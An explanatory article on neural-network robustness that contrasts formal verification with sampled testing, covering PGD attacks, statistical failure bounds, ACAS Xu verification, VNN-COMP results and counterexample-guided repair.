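# Provable and empirical robustness: what verification guarantees and what repair from sampled failures can promise

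## What a proof covers and what a sample covers

In machine learning, a trained system is robust if its outputs stay acceptable when its inputs change in ways that should make no difference. Neural networks, the layered functions behind most current AI systems, are often not robust. A network that identifies a photograph correctly may misidentify it after a change to the pixels too small for a person to see. Researchers call such an altered input an adversarial example.

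Engineers can show that a network withstands these changes in two ways. They can prove it, usually with a program that analyzes every input in a stated set at once, or they can test it on inputs drawn at random or found by a deliberate search. The same choice applies when someone repairs a faulty network. A proof can show that the fault is gone from the whole set, or tests can show that the repaired network passes on the inputs tried. Published figures often blend these two different claims.

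A small image classifier illustrates the difference. In *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017) examined several networks that read handwritten digits from MNIST, a public collection of images. Each image is a grid of 28 by 28 pixels (784 in all), and each pixel has a brightness between 0 and 1. One of the networks has 4,804 internal units and misreads 1.89% of the 10,000 unaltered test images.

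### The terms

Given a test image of a 7, an engineer might require that every image within 0.1 of it in each pixel also gets the label 7. This requirement is a *specification*, which pairs a set of inputs with the outputs allowed on all of them. The set of altered 7s is the *perturbation set*, and the allowance of 0.1 is usually written ε. The perturbation set is a box in 784 dimensions, one per pixel, with the original image at its centre. A specification can also cover more than small changes to one input. For example, one for an aircraft controller might cover a whole range of positions and speeds.

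A *counterexample* is an input covered by the specification on which the network gives a forbidden output, such as an altered 7 that the network classifies as a 1. A single counterexample proves that the network violates the specification.

A *verifier* is a program that tries to prove a specification and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown". *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives the two usual criteria for judging one. A verifier is *sound* if the specification is true whenever it returns "holds", and *complete* if it returns "holds" for every true specification. Neither property is much use alone, because a program that always returns "unknown" is sound and one that always returns "holds" is complete.

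A *falsifier* only looks for counterexamples, so it can disprove a specification but cannot prove one. Szász and colleagues point out that a falsifier that answered "holds" whenever it found no counterexample would count as complete, since it would never reject a true specification, but it would not be sound. The meanings of these terms vary across the literature. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2023) applies "sound" and "complete" to searches for counterexamples, so a complete search is one that finds a counterexample whenever one exists.

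When a sound verifier proves that the specification holds for the whole box around the 7, the proof is a *certificate* for that image. *Repair* means changing a trained network to remove failures while keeping its other behaviour. The *repair set* contains the failures the engineers set out to fix. Any other failure, including one found later, is a *held-out failure*.

Boetius and colleagues state two versions of the repair problem that differ only in their constraints. In the robust version, the new network must give an allowed output for every x in the input set, which imposes infinitely many constraints. In the scenario version, it must do so only for a finite selection of inputs x₁, x₂, …, x_N. Counterexample-guided repair alternates between solving the finite problem and searching for new failures to add to the selection.

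### Why nobody can try them all

We cannot close the gap between "every x" and "the x we tried" by trying every x, because even the box around a single 7 contains too many images. If each of the 784 pixels could take only two values, the darkest and the brightest that the box permits, there would be 2^784 images, or about 10^236. A billion computers, each checking a billion images a second since the beginning of the universe, would have covered fewer than 10^36.

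A proof avoids this problem by working with ranges. Most units in a network like this one are ReLUs, which pass their input on if it is positive and output zero otherwise. The verifier of Tjeng and colleagues first computes bounds on each unit's input that hold throughout the box. If the whole range lies on one side of zero, the verifier can treat the unit as linear throughout the box. At ε = 0.1, this left about 121 of the 4,804 units undecided for an average image. For each of those, the verifier introduces a variable that is either 0 or 1 (off or on). It then passes the resulting problem to a mixed-integer programming solver, which can rule out many on-off combinations at once without checking each one.

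Every test image received either a certificate or a counterexample, and 4.38% had a counterexample. Each image took 3.5 seconds on average.

### Bounds from above and from below

The *loss* measures how badly the network does on one input. For the 7, a convenient choice is the highest score that the network gives to any wrong digit minus its score for "7". If "7" scores 9 and the runner-up scores 4, the loss is −5. A negative loss means a correct reading, and a positive loss means a wrong one. The *worst-case loss* is then the largest value that the loss takes anywhere in the perturbation set S:

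worst-case loss = max over x′ in S of L(x′, y), where y is the correct label.

If the maximum loss over the box is negative, the network is robust on the whole box. Computing this maximum exactly takes a lot of computation, so people estimate it, and what an estimate shows depends on whether it is a lower or an upper bound. An attack produces an actual image in the box, and the loss on that image cannot exceed the maximum, so it is a lower bound. An incomplete verifier uses a somewhat larger set of outputs than the network can produce, so the maximum over that set is an upper bound.

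Suppose an attack on our 7 pushes the loss up to −1, and a quick verifier shows that the loss never exceeds +2. The worst-case loss is then somewhere between −1 and +2, so we don't yet know whether the image is robust. A tighter upper bound below zero, such as −0.5, would prove that it is, and an attack that reached a loss above zero, such as +0.1, would prove that it isn't. An attack that stops at −1 can't prove robustness, however long it ran, and an upper bound of +2 can't show that a counterexample exists. Adversarial training minimises an estimate of the worst-case loss from below, while certified training minimises an estimate from above.

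Over a test set, each of the two bounds becomes a count. Tjeng and colleagues found the exact count, which lies between the two, for four networks of the same design, each trained for a different ε with a method that optimises an upper bound.

| ε | Misread without any change | Counterexample found by the standard attack | Counterexample exists | Not certified by the earlier method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
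| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 5.82% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 17.50% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 35.03% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 62.49% |

At ε = 0.1, the attack missed 27 of the 438 vulnerable images, or about 6%. At ε = 0.4, it missed 976 of 4,898, or about 20%. It was most likely to miss when an image's nearest counterexample lay close to the edge of the box. The earlier verification method made the opposite error, failing to certify 1,351 robust images at ε = 0.4.

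These counts can be restated as shares of success, which gives the two measures common in the literature. *Certified accuracy* is the share of test inputs that the network classifies correctly and for which someone has a certificate. *Empirical robust accuracy* is the share on which a given set of attacks found no counterexample. On the same network and test set, empirical robust accuracy can never be lower than certified accuracy, so *SoK* (2020), a survey of certified robustness, reports accuracy under attack as an upper bound on certified accuracy. For the network at ε = 0.1, empirical robust accuracy is 95.89%, certified accuracy under the earlier method is 94.18%, and true robust accuracy is 95.62%.

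### Projected gradient descent

The standard attack in the table is projected gradient descent (PGD). *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) made it the field's benchmark. For a box like the one described above, PGD works as follows.

1. Pick a random starting image inside the box.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the pixels. For each pixel this tells the attacker whether brightening or darkening it would raise the loss.
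3. Move every pixel by a small fixed step α in the direction that raises the loss. Only the sign of the gradient matters, not its size.
4. Clip any pixel that has left the box back to the nearest allowed value. This is the "projection".
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds, then start again from another random image if time allows.

In symbols, x_next = clip(x + α · sign(∇L)). If a pixel began at 0.50 in the original 7, the box allows 0.40 to 0.60. Say the random start puts it at 0.57, the step is 0.02 and brightening keeps helping. The pixel goes to 0.59, then to 0.61, and the clipping returns it to 0.60. (Despite the name, the attack climbs the loss. It descends only on the loss with its sign reversed.)

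To test how well PGD maximizes the loss, Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 random starts on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly, without outliers, which they took as evidence that other gradient-based methods would do no better. This is decent evidence, but they conceded that the experiment does not rule out isolated peaks with a much higher loss, and one such peak would be enough for a counterexample.

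PGD can also fail because of its fixed step size or its usual loss function, as Croce and Hein (2020) found in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. The usual loss is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct class. When that probability is almost exactly 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero, and PGD has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein showed this on a published classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs. The gradient was zero for nearly every pixel, and PGD achieved little. They then divided all the network's scores by a constant, which doesn't change the network's decision on any image and so leaves the counterexamples the same. PGD now found many more of them, which showed that the robust accuracy measured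 before the division had been high because the attack missed counterexamples that already existed.

### What a clean random test proves

Random sampling does support a precise claim, provided nobody inflates it. Suppose the network fails on a fraction p of the inputs it will meet. The chance that n independent draws all come out clean is (1 − p)^n. Choose a small number δ and ask how large p could be before a clean run became less likely than δ. Solving (1 − p)^n = δ gives the answer:

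with confidence 1 − δ, the failure rate is at most 1 − δ^(1/n).

With n = 1,000 clean draws and δ = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(0.001), or about 0.3%. Here, 95% confidence means only that if the true rate were above 0.3%, a test of this size would come out clean less than one time in twenty.

An error rate of 0.3% still permits about 30,000 misreadings in ten million digits. The bound on the failure rate shrinks in inverse proportion to the number of draws (for δ = 0.05 it is close to 3/n), so showing that the rate is below one in ten million takes about thirty million draws without a failure. Kalra and Paddock applied the same formula to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*. American drivers cause 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95% confidence that autonomous cars do no worse, a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death, which would take a hundred cars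 about 12.5 years of driving day and night.

A network can also have counterexamples despite a low failure rate. *A Statistical Approach to Assessing Neural Network Robustness* (Webb, Rainforth and colleagues, 2018) showed this on a network small enough for exact verification, which has six inputs and predicts whether two cars will collide. Of the 500 specifications that came with it, 172 have counterexamples. Webb and colleagues drew ten billion random inputs for each specification and found no counterexample for 8 of the 172. By the formula, ten billion draws without a failure put the failure rate below about 3 in ten billion. That bound may well hold in all eight cases, even though the network violates all eight specifications.

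Webb and colleagues also used a staged sampling method. It draws inputs, keeps the 10% that came closest to failing, samples new inputs around those, and repeats, then multiplies the fractions from each stage to estimate the probability of failure. This found a counterexample for all 172 specifications, typically in three seconds, compared with three minutes for plain sampling. *RoMA* (2021), a later paper on statistical measures of robustness, also calls plain sampling infeasible because adversarial inputs are so sparse. But as with any sampling method, a staged search that finds no failures doesn't prove there are none, because it has to stop at some tiny probability and treat anything below it as zero.

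### Three conditions, and the attacker

The formula holds only under three conditions, which are easy to break: the test inputs come from the same distribution as the inputs in use, the tester draws new ones after the last repair, and nobody is searching for failures.

The test digits must come from the same distribution as the digits in use. They do not if the test digits come from tidy writers and the digits in use come from a wet delivery form. They also do not if a tester samples uniformly from the box around each 7, because real smudges and scanner noise are not uniformly distributed.

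Fresh draws matter because the formula assumes that the network does not depend on the test sample. Suppose engineers draw 1,000 images, find three failures, repair the network on those three and run the same 1,000 again. They now get zero failures, but the formula's figure of 0.3% is not valid because they adjusted the network until it passed on this particular sample. They need to test the repaired network on 1,000 new images. Teams that test and fix in a loop routinely break the formula's assumption.

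A low failure rate on random samples does not protect a network against an attacker. Suppose counterexamples fill one part in 10^12 of the box around an image of a 7. Random noise will almost never land on one, but an attacker using projected gradient descent (PGD) may find one in a few dozen steps, then submit it as often as the system accepts it. The failure rate then equals the share of traffic the attacker controls. This can be described as a change of distribution, but the attacker chooses the new distribution after studying the network, so no earlier sample can represent it. Webb and colleagues acknowledge that when there is an effective adversary, the distance to the nearest counterexample may matter more than how common counterexamples are.

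Randomized smoothing can still produce a certificate from random draws, because it redefines the classifier as a vote over noisy copies of its input. For an ordinary network, a certificate over the whole box is the only one of these results that holds against every attack inside the box.

### Certified accuracy is half proof and half sample

The exact result of Tjeng and colleagues at ε = 0.1 amounts to a certified accuracy of 95.62%. It consists of 9,562 proofs, each covering one box around one test image. These proofs hold regardless of how the images were chosen or what an attacker tries inside the boxes. They do not establish the separate claim that the network is 95.62% safe.

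The percentage describes 10,000 particular images. As a forecast for new digits, it is an estimate from a sample, with a margin of error of about 0.4 percentage points either way at 95% confidence, and it depends on the new digits resembling the test set. No theorem covers this extrapolation. An engineer could run the verifier on each new digit, at 3.5 seconds apiece, to learn whether the network gives the same label throughout the box around it. The verifier cannot determine whether that label is right, because nobody has supplied the correct answer. If the network misreads a digit, there can still be a valid proof that it gives the same wrong label throughout the box.

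### Four kinds of held-out test

Without a proof, a repair's value depends on how well it handles failures outside the repair set. Those failures can differ from the repair set in several respects, and handling failures that differ in one respect is little evidence that the repair will handle failures that differ in another.

Engineers can test a repair on new inputs from the same attack. For example, they run PGD on 1,000 digits, repair the network on the counterexamples, and then test it on PGD counterexamples from 1,000 other digits. If it classifies these correctly, the repair has generalised beyond the counterexamples it was built from. If the other digits are fresh random draws and the engineers rerun PGD on the repaired network, the zero-failure formula applies, but it bounds only how often this attack succeeds. The share of digits that have a counterexample may be larger, as the table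 above shows.

A tester can keep the specification and change the attack method. Croce and Hein combined two improved versions of PGD with two attacks of a different design, one of which uses no gradients, and tested more than 50 models from 35 papers. Robust accuracy was lower than originally reported for all but one model, and for 13 models the drop exceeded 10%. Most of the original papers had used PGD or something weaker. A robust accuracy figure is therefore hard to interpret without knowing which attacks produced it.

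A fresh attacker studies the repaired system and designs a search against it, instead of replaying attacks that worked on its predecessor. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) did this for thirteen published defences and substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen. The inventors of nearly all of them had already tried attacks adapted to their own defence, but often they had borrowed an attack that broke an earlier defence without asking what the new one would require. One defence used units that make the network's output jump erratically as the input changes, which ruins the gradient for an attacker but does not remove the counterexamples. Tramèr and colleagues found that no single strategy would have worked against all thirteen defences, and they concluded that such attacks cannot be automated. The strength of the test therefore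 depends on the skill of the people who carry it out, which makes it hard to compare a pass in one paper with a pass in another.

*Inputs outside the specification.* This is the only one of the four that affects certified networks as much as tested ones, because a certificate for changes up to 0.1 does not cover a change of 0.11. *Advances in adversarial attacks and defenses in computer vision* (2021), a survey, describes the "Shadow Attack" of Ghiasi and colleagues, which alters an image by more than the certified distance without people noticing and causes the defence to issue a certificate for the altered image. The theorem behind the certificate remains true, but it covers a smaller set of changes than those people fail to notice.

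Training a network to be robust inside the specification may even make it less robust outside it. Webb and colleagues followed an MNIST network through 100 rounds of certified training for changes of up to 0.1 and measured how common counterexamples were at larger distances. Counterexamples at 0.2 became rarer as training went on, but those at 0.3 began to become more common after about 20 rounds.

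## Verifying and repairing an aircraft collision-avoidance network

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for aircraft without a pilot on board. Researchers have used its 45 small neural networks to test verifiers since 2017. The specifications for ACAS Xu cover ranges of flight situations, whereas those for the digit classifier covered small changes to one image.

Each network receives five numbers about an encounter with another aircraft, the intruder: the distance to the intruder, the direction to it, its heading, and the speeds of the two aircraft. The network returns a score for each of five possible advisories: "clear of conflict" (stay on course), weak left, weak right, strong left and strong right. The system issues the advisory with the lowest score. It chooses among 45 networks based on its previous advisory and the time left until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network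 has six layers of 50 ReLUs and about 13,000 weights, the numbers that training sets.

Katz and colleagues formulated ten safety properties for these networks in *Reluplex* (2017), which introduced the verifier of the same name. One of them, φ2, applies when the intruder is at least 55,947.691 feet away (about 17 kilometres) and flying at no more than 60 feet per second, while the system's own aircraft flies at 1,145 feet per second or more. In every such situation, "clear of conflict", the advice to stay on course, must not have the highest of the five scores. Because the lowest score wins, φ2 requires only that staying on course is never the least recommended option, so a network could satisfy it even if it advised a sharp left turn in all these situations.

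Many of the networks violate even this weak requirement. In *SpecRepair*, Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues (2021) mapped one network's failures for an intruder flying at only 7.5 feet per second. They found a whole region of positions where staying on course had the worst score.

Reluplex returns either a proof or a counterexample, but it needs a lot of computation. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the original runs took between seconds and days, and that some never finished. The 2025 competition included 186 of these problems: four properties on all 45 networks and six properties on one network each. Three verifiers solved all 186 within the limit of 116 seconds per problem. The property holds in 139 cases and fails in 47.

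### Splitting a problem until the bounds suffice

A network with one input and two ReLUs is enough to show how a verifier reaches a proof:

y = 1.5 − ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x), with x anywhere from −1 to 1.

The specification requires y to stay above zero. The two ReLUs sum to |x|, so y never falls below 0.5. A verifier has to establish this from ranges of values.

*Interval arithmetic* computes the range of each quantity from the ranges of the quantities that feed into it. Since x lies between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) lies between 0 and 1, and so does ReLU(−x). The lowest possible y is then 1.5 − 1 − 1 = −0.5. This lower bound is correct, but it is below zero and so proves nothing. It is loose because the calculation treats the two ReLUs as independent, when both could equal 1 only if x were 1 and −1 at once. (Interval bounds are so cheap to compute that engineers also use them as a training loss.)

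We now split the input range at zero. For x from 0 to 1, ReLU(−x) is always 0 and ReLU(x) is at most 1, so y is at least 0.5. For x from −1 to 0, ReLU(x) is always 0 and ReLU(−x) is at most 1, so y is again at least 0.5. The two halves cover every input, which completes the proof.

This method is called *branch and bound*. The verifier bounds the output over the whole input set. If the bound is inconclusive, the verifier divides the set and bounds each part, repeating this for any part that remains undecided. If it finds an input that violates the specification, it returns that input as a counterexample. It can divide the range of an input, as in the example, or split an undecided ReLU into its "on" and "off" cases. Once it has fixed every ReLU in some part as on or off, the network is linear there and a solver can find the exact minimum, which makes the method complete as well as sound.

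Tighter bounds reduce the number of splits a proof needs. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) never exceeds (1 + x)/2, the straight line joining its values at the endpoints, and ReLU(−x) never exceeds (1 − x)/2. These two lines add up to 1 for every x, so y is at least 0.5, and the proof needs no split. Linear bounds work here because they keep x in the formula, which preserves the connection between the two ReLUs. The best current verifiers pass linear bounds through the whole network and split only where those bounds are too loose.

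The number of splits can still grow exponentially, because n undecided ReLUs have up to 2^n combinations of on and off. For the 300 ReLUs in an ACAS Xu network, that is about 10^90. Splitting the inputs works well for ACAS Xu, because halving the range of each of its five inputs produces only 32 parts. Halving the range of each pixel in a digit image would produce 2^784 parts.

Theory also suggests that verification takes exponential time in the worst case, because the problem is NP-hard. One of the competition's benchmarks, made of networks built from 3-SAT problems, shows why. The task in 3-SAT is to decide whether any assignment of true and false to a set of variables satisfies a list of conditions, each on three variables. Each network has one input per variable and two outputs. The first output reaches 1 only if the inputs satisfy every condition, and the second rises above zero if any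 input is something other than 0 or 1. Deciding whether some input brings the first output to 1 while the second stays at or below zero therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. Every known method for 3-SAT takes exponential time on the hardest cases, so a verifier that was fast on all networks would be a major discovery. Most problems are easier than the worst case. Three tools in the competition solved all 100 of these instances, which had up to 100 variables, although another solved only 18.

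### How far verifiers reach

VNN-COMP is an annual contest in which research teams run their verifiers on the same problems. Seven tools competed in 2025. The main track had 2,699 instances, each consisting of a network, a specification and a time limit. The winner, α,β-CROWN, solved 2,575 of them, or 95%. It combines linear bounds with branch and bound on a graphics processor.

This figure makes performance look better than it is, because 1,080 of the instances involve two tiny sentence classifiers. The results for individual benchmarks, some from a second track, vary more.

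| Networks | Weights | Instances | Solved by the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentence classifiers | 4,000 | 1,080 | 100% |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 186 | 100% |
| Small vision transformers | 68,000 to 76,000 | 200 | 62.5% |
| Image classifiers for CIFAR-100 | 2.5 to 3.8 million | 200 | 64.5% |
| Image classifier for TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 200 | 87.5% |
| VGG-16 image classifier | 138 million | 18 | 100% |

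The number of weights is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. VGG-16 is by far the largest network in the table, but some of its specifications allow changes to only a single pixel. The vision transformers are about two thousand times smaller but much harder to verify, partly because they contain operations more complicated than ReLUs. The percentages also depend on the choice of images. For CIFAR-100 and the transformers, the people who proposed the benchmarks removed images that a quick method could already verify, so the 64.5% is a success rate on difficult cases, not a certified accuracy.

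None of the benchmarks verifies a language model. The sentence classifiers come closest, but each takes as input 30 numbers that a separate language model has computed from a sentence. The proofs cover only the small classifier, not the language model.

The tools also contradicted one another. Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so the organisers settled disagreements by running the network on the claimed counterexample. They counted 62 answers as wrong or unsupported when they required an exact violation. Because rounding can make the same counterexample succeed on one computer and fail on another, they also tried allowing a discrepancy of one millionth, which raised the count to 495. SobolBox, a falsifier that can answer "holds" merely because it has found no counterexample, gave 437 of those answers. α,β-CROWN had no wrong answers under either rule.

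One benchmark tested soundness directly with 50 instances, each with a counterexample planted where standard attacks are unlikely to find it. α,β-CROWN, whose team proposed the benchmark, found all 50 counterexamples. NeuralSAT, which came second overall, found 30 and wrongly reported that the specification held in the other 12 cases it answered. CORA made the same error 18 times. Under the exact rule, the organisers gave NeuralSAT and CORA credit for these wrong answers. A method that is sound in theory can therefore still produce false proofs when implemented, and a contest may not catch them.

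The next round of results was due in Lisbon in late July 2026 (Wooding, 2026, *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation*), so the 2025 figures may understate what verifiers can now do.

### Repair with a verifier in the loop

Once a verifier has found a counterexample to φ2, an engineer could retrain the network to handle that input correctly, but the new network might fail on a neighbouring one. *Counterexample-guided repair* therefore puts the verifier in a loop. The engineer finds a violation, adds it to the repair set, retrains the network under the constraint that it handles every input in the set correctly, and searches again. The loop stops only when a sound and complete verifier proves that no violation is left.

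To turn this into an optimisation problem, one needs a number that indicates how well an output meets the specification. For φ2, it is the highest of the other four scores minus the score for "clear of conflict". If "clear of conflict" scores 20 and the next highest score is 17, the result is −3, and the network violates φ2 at that input. A value of zero or more means that it complies. Writing f for this number and θ for the weights, each retraining step solves

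minimise J(θ), subject to f(net(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for every counterexample xᵢ found so far.

J measures what the repair should preserve, such as accuracy on the original task. The verifier then searches for the input that minimizes f.

If the loop ends, its result is as good as any repair could be, as Boetius and colleagues prove. The last retraining step found the lowest J among networks that handle the listed counterexamples. Every network that meets the full specification also handles those counterexamples, so none of them can have a lower J. (Retraining often finds only a local minimum, in which case the result is the best repair only among nearby networks.)

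The guarantee depends on the search that ends the loop. Boetius and colleagues require this search to be what they call "complete", which corresponds to soundness in a verifier. Without this property, the loop can stop while the network still has counterexamples.

A verifier is slow, however, and most rounds of the loop need only a counterexample and not a proof. SpecRepair, the tool that Bauer-Marquart and colleagues built, therefore runs a fast falsifier first. The falsifier is a general-purpose optimiser that tries to push f below zero. When it finds counterexamples, SpecRepair resumes training with an enlarged loss:

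original loss + Σ μᵢ · max(0, −f(net(xᵢ))).

A counterexample with f = −3 adds 3μᵢ to the loss, where μᵢ is a penalty weight that SpecRepair updates during repair. A counterexample that the network now handles correctly adds nothing. SpecRepair keeps the original loss in the sum so that the network doesn't lose accuracy while it learns to handle the counterexamples correctly.

SpecRepair calls the verifier only when the falsifier finds no violations. If the verifier then finds one, SpecRepair returns to retraining. Ideally, the verifier runs only once, to produce the final proof. The falsifier speeds up the process without weakening the guarantee, because the proof doesn't depend on how well the falsifier searches.

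### When the loop never ends

The guarantee is useful only if the repair loop finishes, and Boetius and colleagues give an example with a single weight in which it never does. The network computes net(x) = θ − x, and its output must be non-negative for every x from 0 to 1, which requires θ to be at least 1. The repair should also keep θ as close to zero as possible, so the correct value is exactly 1.

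The loop begins with θ = 0. Suppose the verifier returns the counterexample x = 1/6, where the output is −1/6. The smallest change that removes it is θ = 1/6. The verifier next returns x = 1/4, and the repair moves θ to 1/4. Then come 3/10, 1/3, 5/14 and so on. The Nth counterexample is

x = 1/2 − 1/(N + 2),

and after each repair θ has the same value. All these counterexamples are genuine, and every repair removes the new one along with all the earlier ones. But θ never reaches 1/2. After a thousand rounds the network passes on all thousand failures in the repair set and still fails on more than half of the interval.

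A verifier that returned the *most-violating* counterexample, the input with the lowest f, would return x = 1 in the first round. The repair would then set θ to 1, and the loop would end. Boetius and colleagues call such a verifier "optimal" and one that stops at the first counterexample it finds "early-exit". Both are sound and complete, so either could confirm that a finished repair is correct, and they differ only in which counterexamples they return during the repair.

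The sequence in the example is contrived. A verifier that picked a failing input at random each time would, on average, halve the failing part of the interval each round, leaving about a millionth of it after 20 rounds. Sampling would then rarely detect a failure, but the loop would still not end, because θ would approach 1 without reaching it.

The repair loop can run forever even when the verifier always returns the most-violating counterexample. Boetius and colleagues show this with a second problem, this time with an unbounded input set, which asks for the θ that minimises ReLU(−θ) while satisfying ReLU(−θ) + ReLU(θ − x) ≥ 1 for every real number x. The right answer is θ = −1, which meets the requirement everywhere and gives ReLU(−θ) = 1. But any positive θ gives ReLU(−θ) = 0, so the repair step selects positive values when they satisfy the counterexamples found so far. If the verifier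 returns x = 5, the repair can set θ to 6. The verifier can then return x = 6, the repair can raise θ to 7, and the process can continue this way, with θ moving further from −1 each time.

Their results on whether the loop must end are as follows.

| What is being repaired | Input set | Counterexamples used | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression model, linear support vector machine, deep linear network | Bounded, with flat sides | Most-violating | Yes |
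| Linear classifier or single ReLU | Box | Most-violating | Yes |
| Neural network | Bounded | Most-violating | Unknown |
| Neural network | Unbounded | Most-violating | No |
| Any model | Any | Whichever the verifier finds first | No |

"No" means there is no general guarantee, though individual repairs may still finish. The two positive results also assume a linear specification, which compares a weighted sum of the outputs with a fixed number.

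The positive results rely on f being linear in the input. The lowest value of f over a flat-sided set then occurs at one of finitely many corners, so the verifier must eventually return a corner that is already in the repair set. The current model handles that corner correctly, so f is non-negative there. Since this is the lowest value, the specification holds everywhere in the set. The argument fails for a network with several layers because its worst input can lie anywhere inside the set and can move whenever the weights change.

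The case of bounded input sets, which matters most in practice, is therefore still open. Robustness specifications for images have bounded input sets, and so does φ2, because each ACAS Xu network accepts only a limited range of distances and speeds.

For linear models, the corner argument also leads to a better repair method. Boetius and colleagues applied it to small regression models that predict where an entry sits in a sorted database. Each model has one input, so each requirement only needs checking at the two ends of a range. They gave all these conditions to a standard solver in a single step. With an allowed error of 100 places, 72% of the repaired models met their specification, compared with 58% for SpecRepair, which they limited to two rounds. Apart from the effect of a small safety margin in the conditions, the solver fails only when no model of this kind can meet the specification,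 so the remaining 28% could not be repaired.

### What happened when they ran it

Boetius and colleagues also tested the loop on real networks, using SpecRepair's retraining method and a limit of three hours per repair. They repaired all 34 ACAS Xu networks that violate φ2. They repaired a small MNIST classifier 50 times, each time for a different group of 25 training images on which it was not robust to changes of up to 0.03 per pixel.

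All 34 ACAS Xu repairs and all 50 MNIST repairs succeeded with the early-exit verifier, which has no guarantee of finishing. With the optimal verifier, about 82% of the ACAS Xu and 96% of the MNIST repairs succeeded, and the rest ran out of time. The optimal verifier usually needed fewer rounds, but the time it took to search for the worst counterexample in each round outweighed that advantage.

None of the failed repairs ran for an exceptionally high number of rounds, so there was no sign of the endless loop. One possible reason is that the version of SpecRepair used here requires f to be at least 0.0001, not just zero, at each repaired counterexample. In the example with θ − x, this margin would raise θ by more than 0.0001 per round, so the loop would end within 10,000 rounds. A similar argument applies to a network whose weights stay within fixed limits. Those limits restrict how fast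 its output can change with its input, so a new counterexample must lie at least some minimum distance from all the repaired ones, and a bounded set has room for only finitely many such points. With hundreds of inputs, that number can be far too large to be useful in practice.

Falsifiers saved time on some networks but not others. On MNIST, a version of PGD found counterexamples about ten times as fast as the early-exit verifier. Repair was fastest with this attack in 70% of cases and with the verifier alone in 26%. On the ACAS Xu networks, the same attack generally found nothing, although a verifier had already shown that every one of them has counterexamples to φ2. Testing with PGD alone would therefore have passed faulty networks. SpecRepair's own falsifier found counterexamples there about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the overall gain was smaller because it sometimes led to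 more repair rounds or to slower verifier runs at the end.

The repairs did little damage to the networks' other behaviour. Boetius and colleagues compared each repaired ACAS Xu network with the original on a grid of more than 24 million inputs, leaving out the counterexamples, and found a median agreement of 99.6%. The repaired MNIST networks had a median test accuracy of about 97.4%, close to the original's 97%.

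These comparisons are tests, and only the repaired specification is proved to hold. For ACAS Xu, the proof covers every situation to which φ2 applies, so no held-out failures of φ2 remain. It does not cover the other properties, which an engineer would have to verify again because retraining could have broken them. For MNIST, the proof covers the boxes around 25 training images. Boetius and colleagues acknowledge that specifications of this size have no practical relevance and chose them so that they could run many experiments. They do not report whether the repaired classifier also became more robust on other images.

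### Sampling the constraints instead

An engineer could also skip the search, draw N inputs at random, and choose weights that satisfy the specification on all of them. This is the scenario version of the repair problem. Campi and Garatti proved in *The Exact Feasibility of Randomized Solutions of Uncertain Convex Programs* (2008) how far one can trust the result. Let d be the number of adjustable weights, and let V be the share of all inputs, weighted by how likely they are to be drawn, on which the solution violates the specification. Then

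probability that V > p ≤ Σ (from i = 0 to d − 1) C(N, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(N − i),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from N. The right-hand side is the chance of getting fewer than d heads in N tosses of a coin that lands heads with probability p.

The network net(x) = θ − x has one weight, so d = 1 and the sum has a single term, (1 − p)^N. This is the formula for a clean random test, but here it applies to the same inputs the engineer used for the repair. If the engineer draws N numbers uniformly at random from 0 to 1, the repair sets θ to the largest of them. The network then fails on more than a share p of the interval only if all N draws fall below 1 − p, which has probability (1 − p)^N. With 1,000 draws, the bound is again 0.3% at 95% confidence. A thousand counterexamples from the contrived verifier left the network failing on more than half of the interval because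 that verifier did not choose them at random.

The bound weakens quickly as the number of weights, d, grows. In N tosses the coin lands heads about pN times, so getting fewer than d heads is unlikely only when pN is well above d. The bound therefore can't rule out a share p much smaller than d/N. For the roughly 13,000 weights of an ACAS Xu network, a bound of 0.3% at 95% confidence would take about 4.5 million sampled inputs instead of 1,000. For an image classifier with 3.8 million weights, it would take more than a billion. If there are fewer samples than weights, the right-hand side equals 1 and the bound gives no guarantee.

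The theorem does not apply to neural networks because it requires a convex problem. In a convex problem, among other things, if two settings of the weights satisfy a constraint, their average must satisfy it too. Networks break this condition because swapping two units in a layer, together with their connections, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so the original and swapped weights satisfy the same constraints. But averaging the two sets of weights makes the two units identical, and the resulting network may behave quite differently.

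Engineers can avoid both problems by testing the repaired network on fresh random inputs. The formula for a clean random test then applies, however many weights the network has.

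## Training image classifiers for certificates with approximate bounds

Instead of repairing a finished network, engineers can train one from the outset so that a verifier can prove it robust, which is called *certified training*. Training on PGD's adversarial examples does not achieve this. In *CTBENCH*, a comparison of certified training methods, Mao, Balauca and Vechev (2025) trained a seven-layer CIFAR-10 classifier this way, allowing each colour value to change by up to 2/255 (two of the 256 brightness levels). The network classified 72.41% of the test images correctly under attack, but a strong verifier given 1,000 seconds per image failed to certify any of the first ten.

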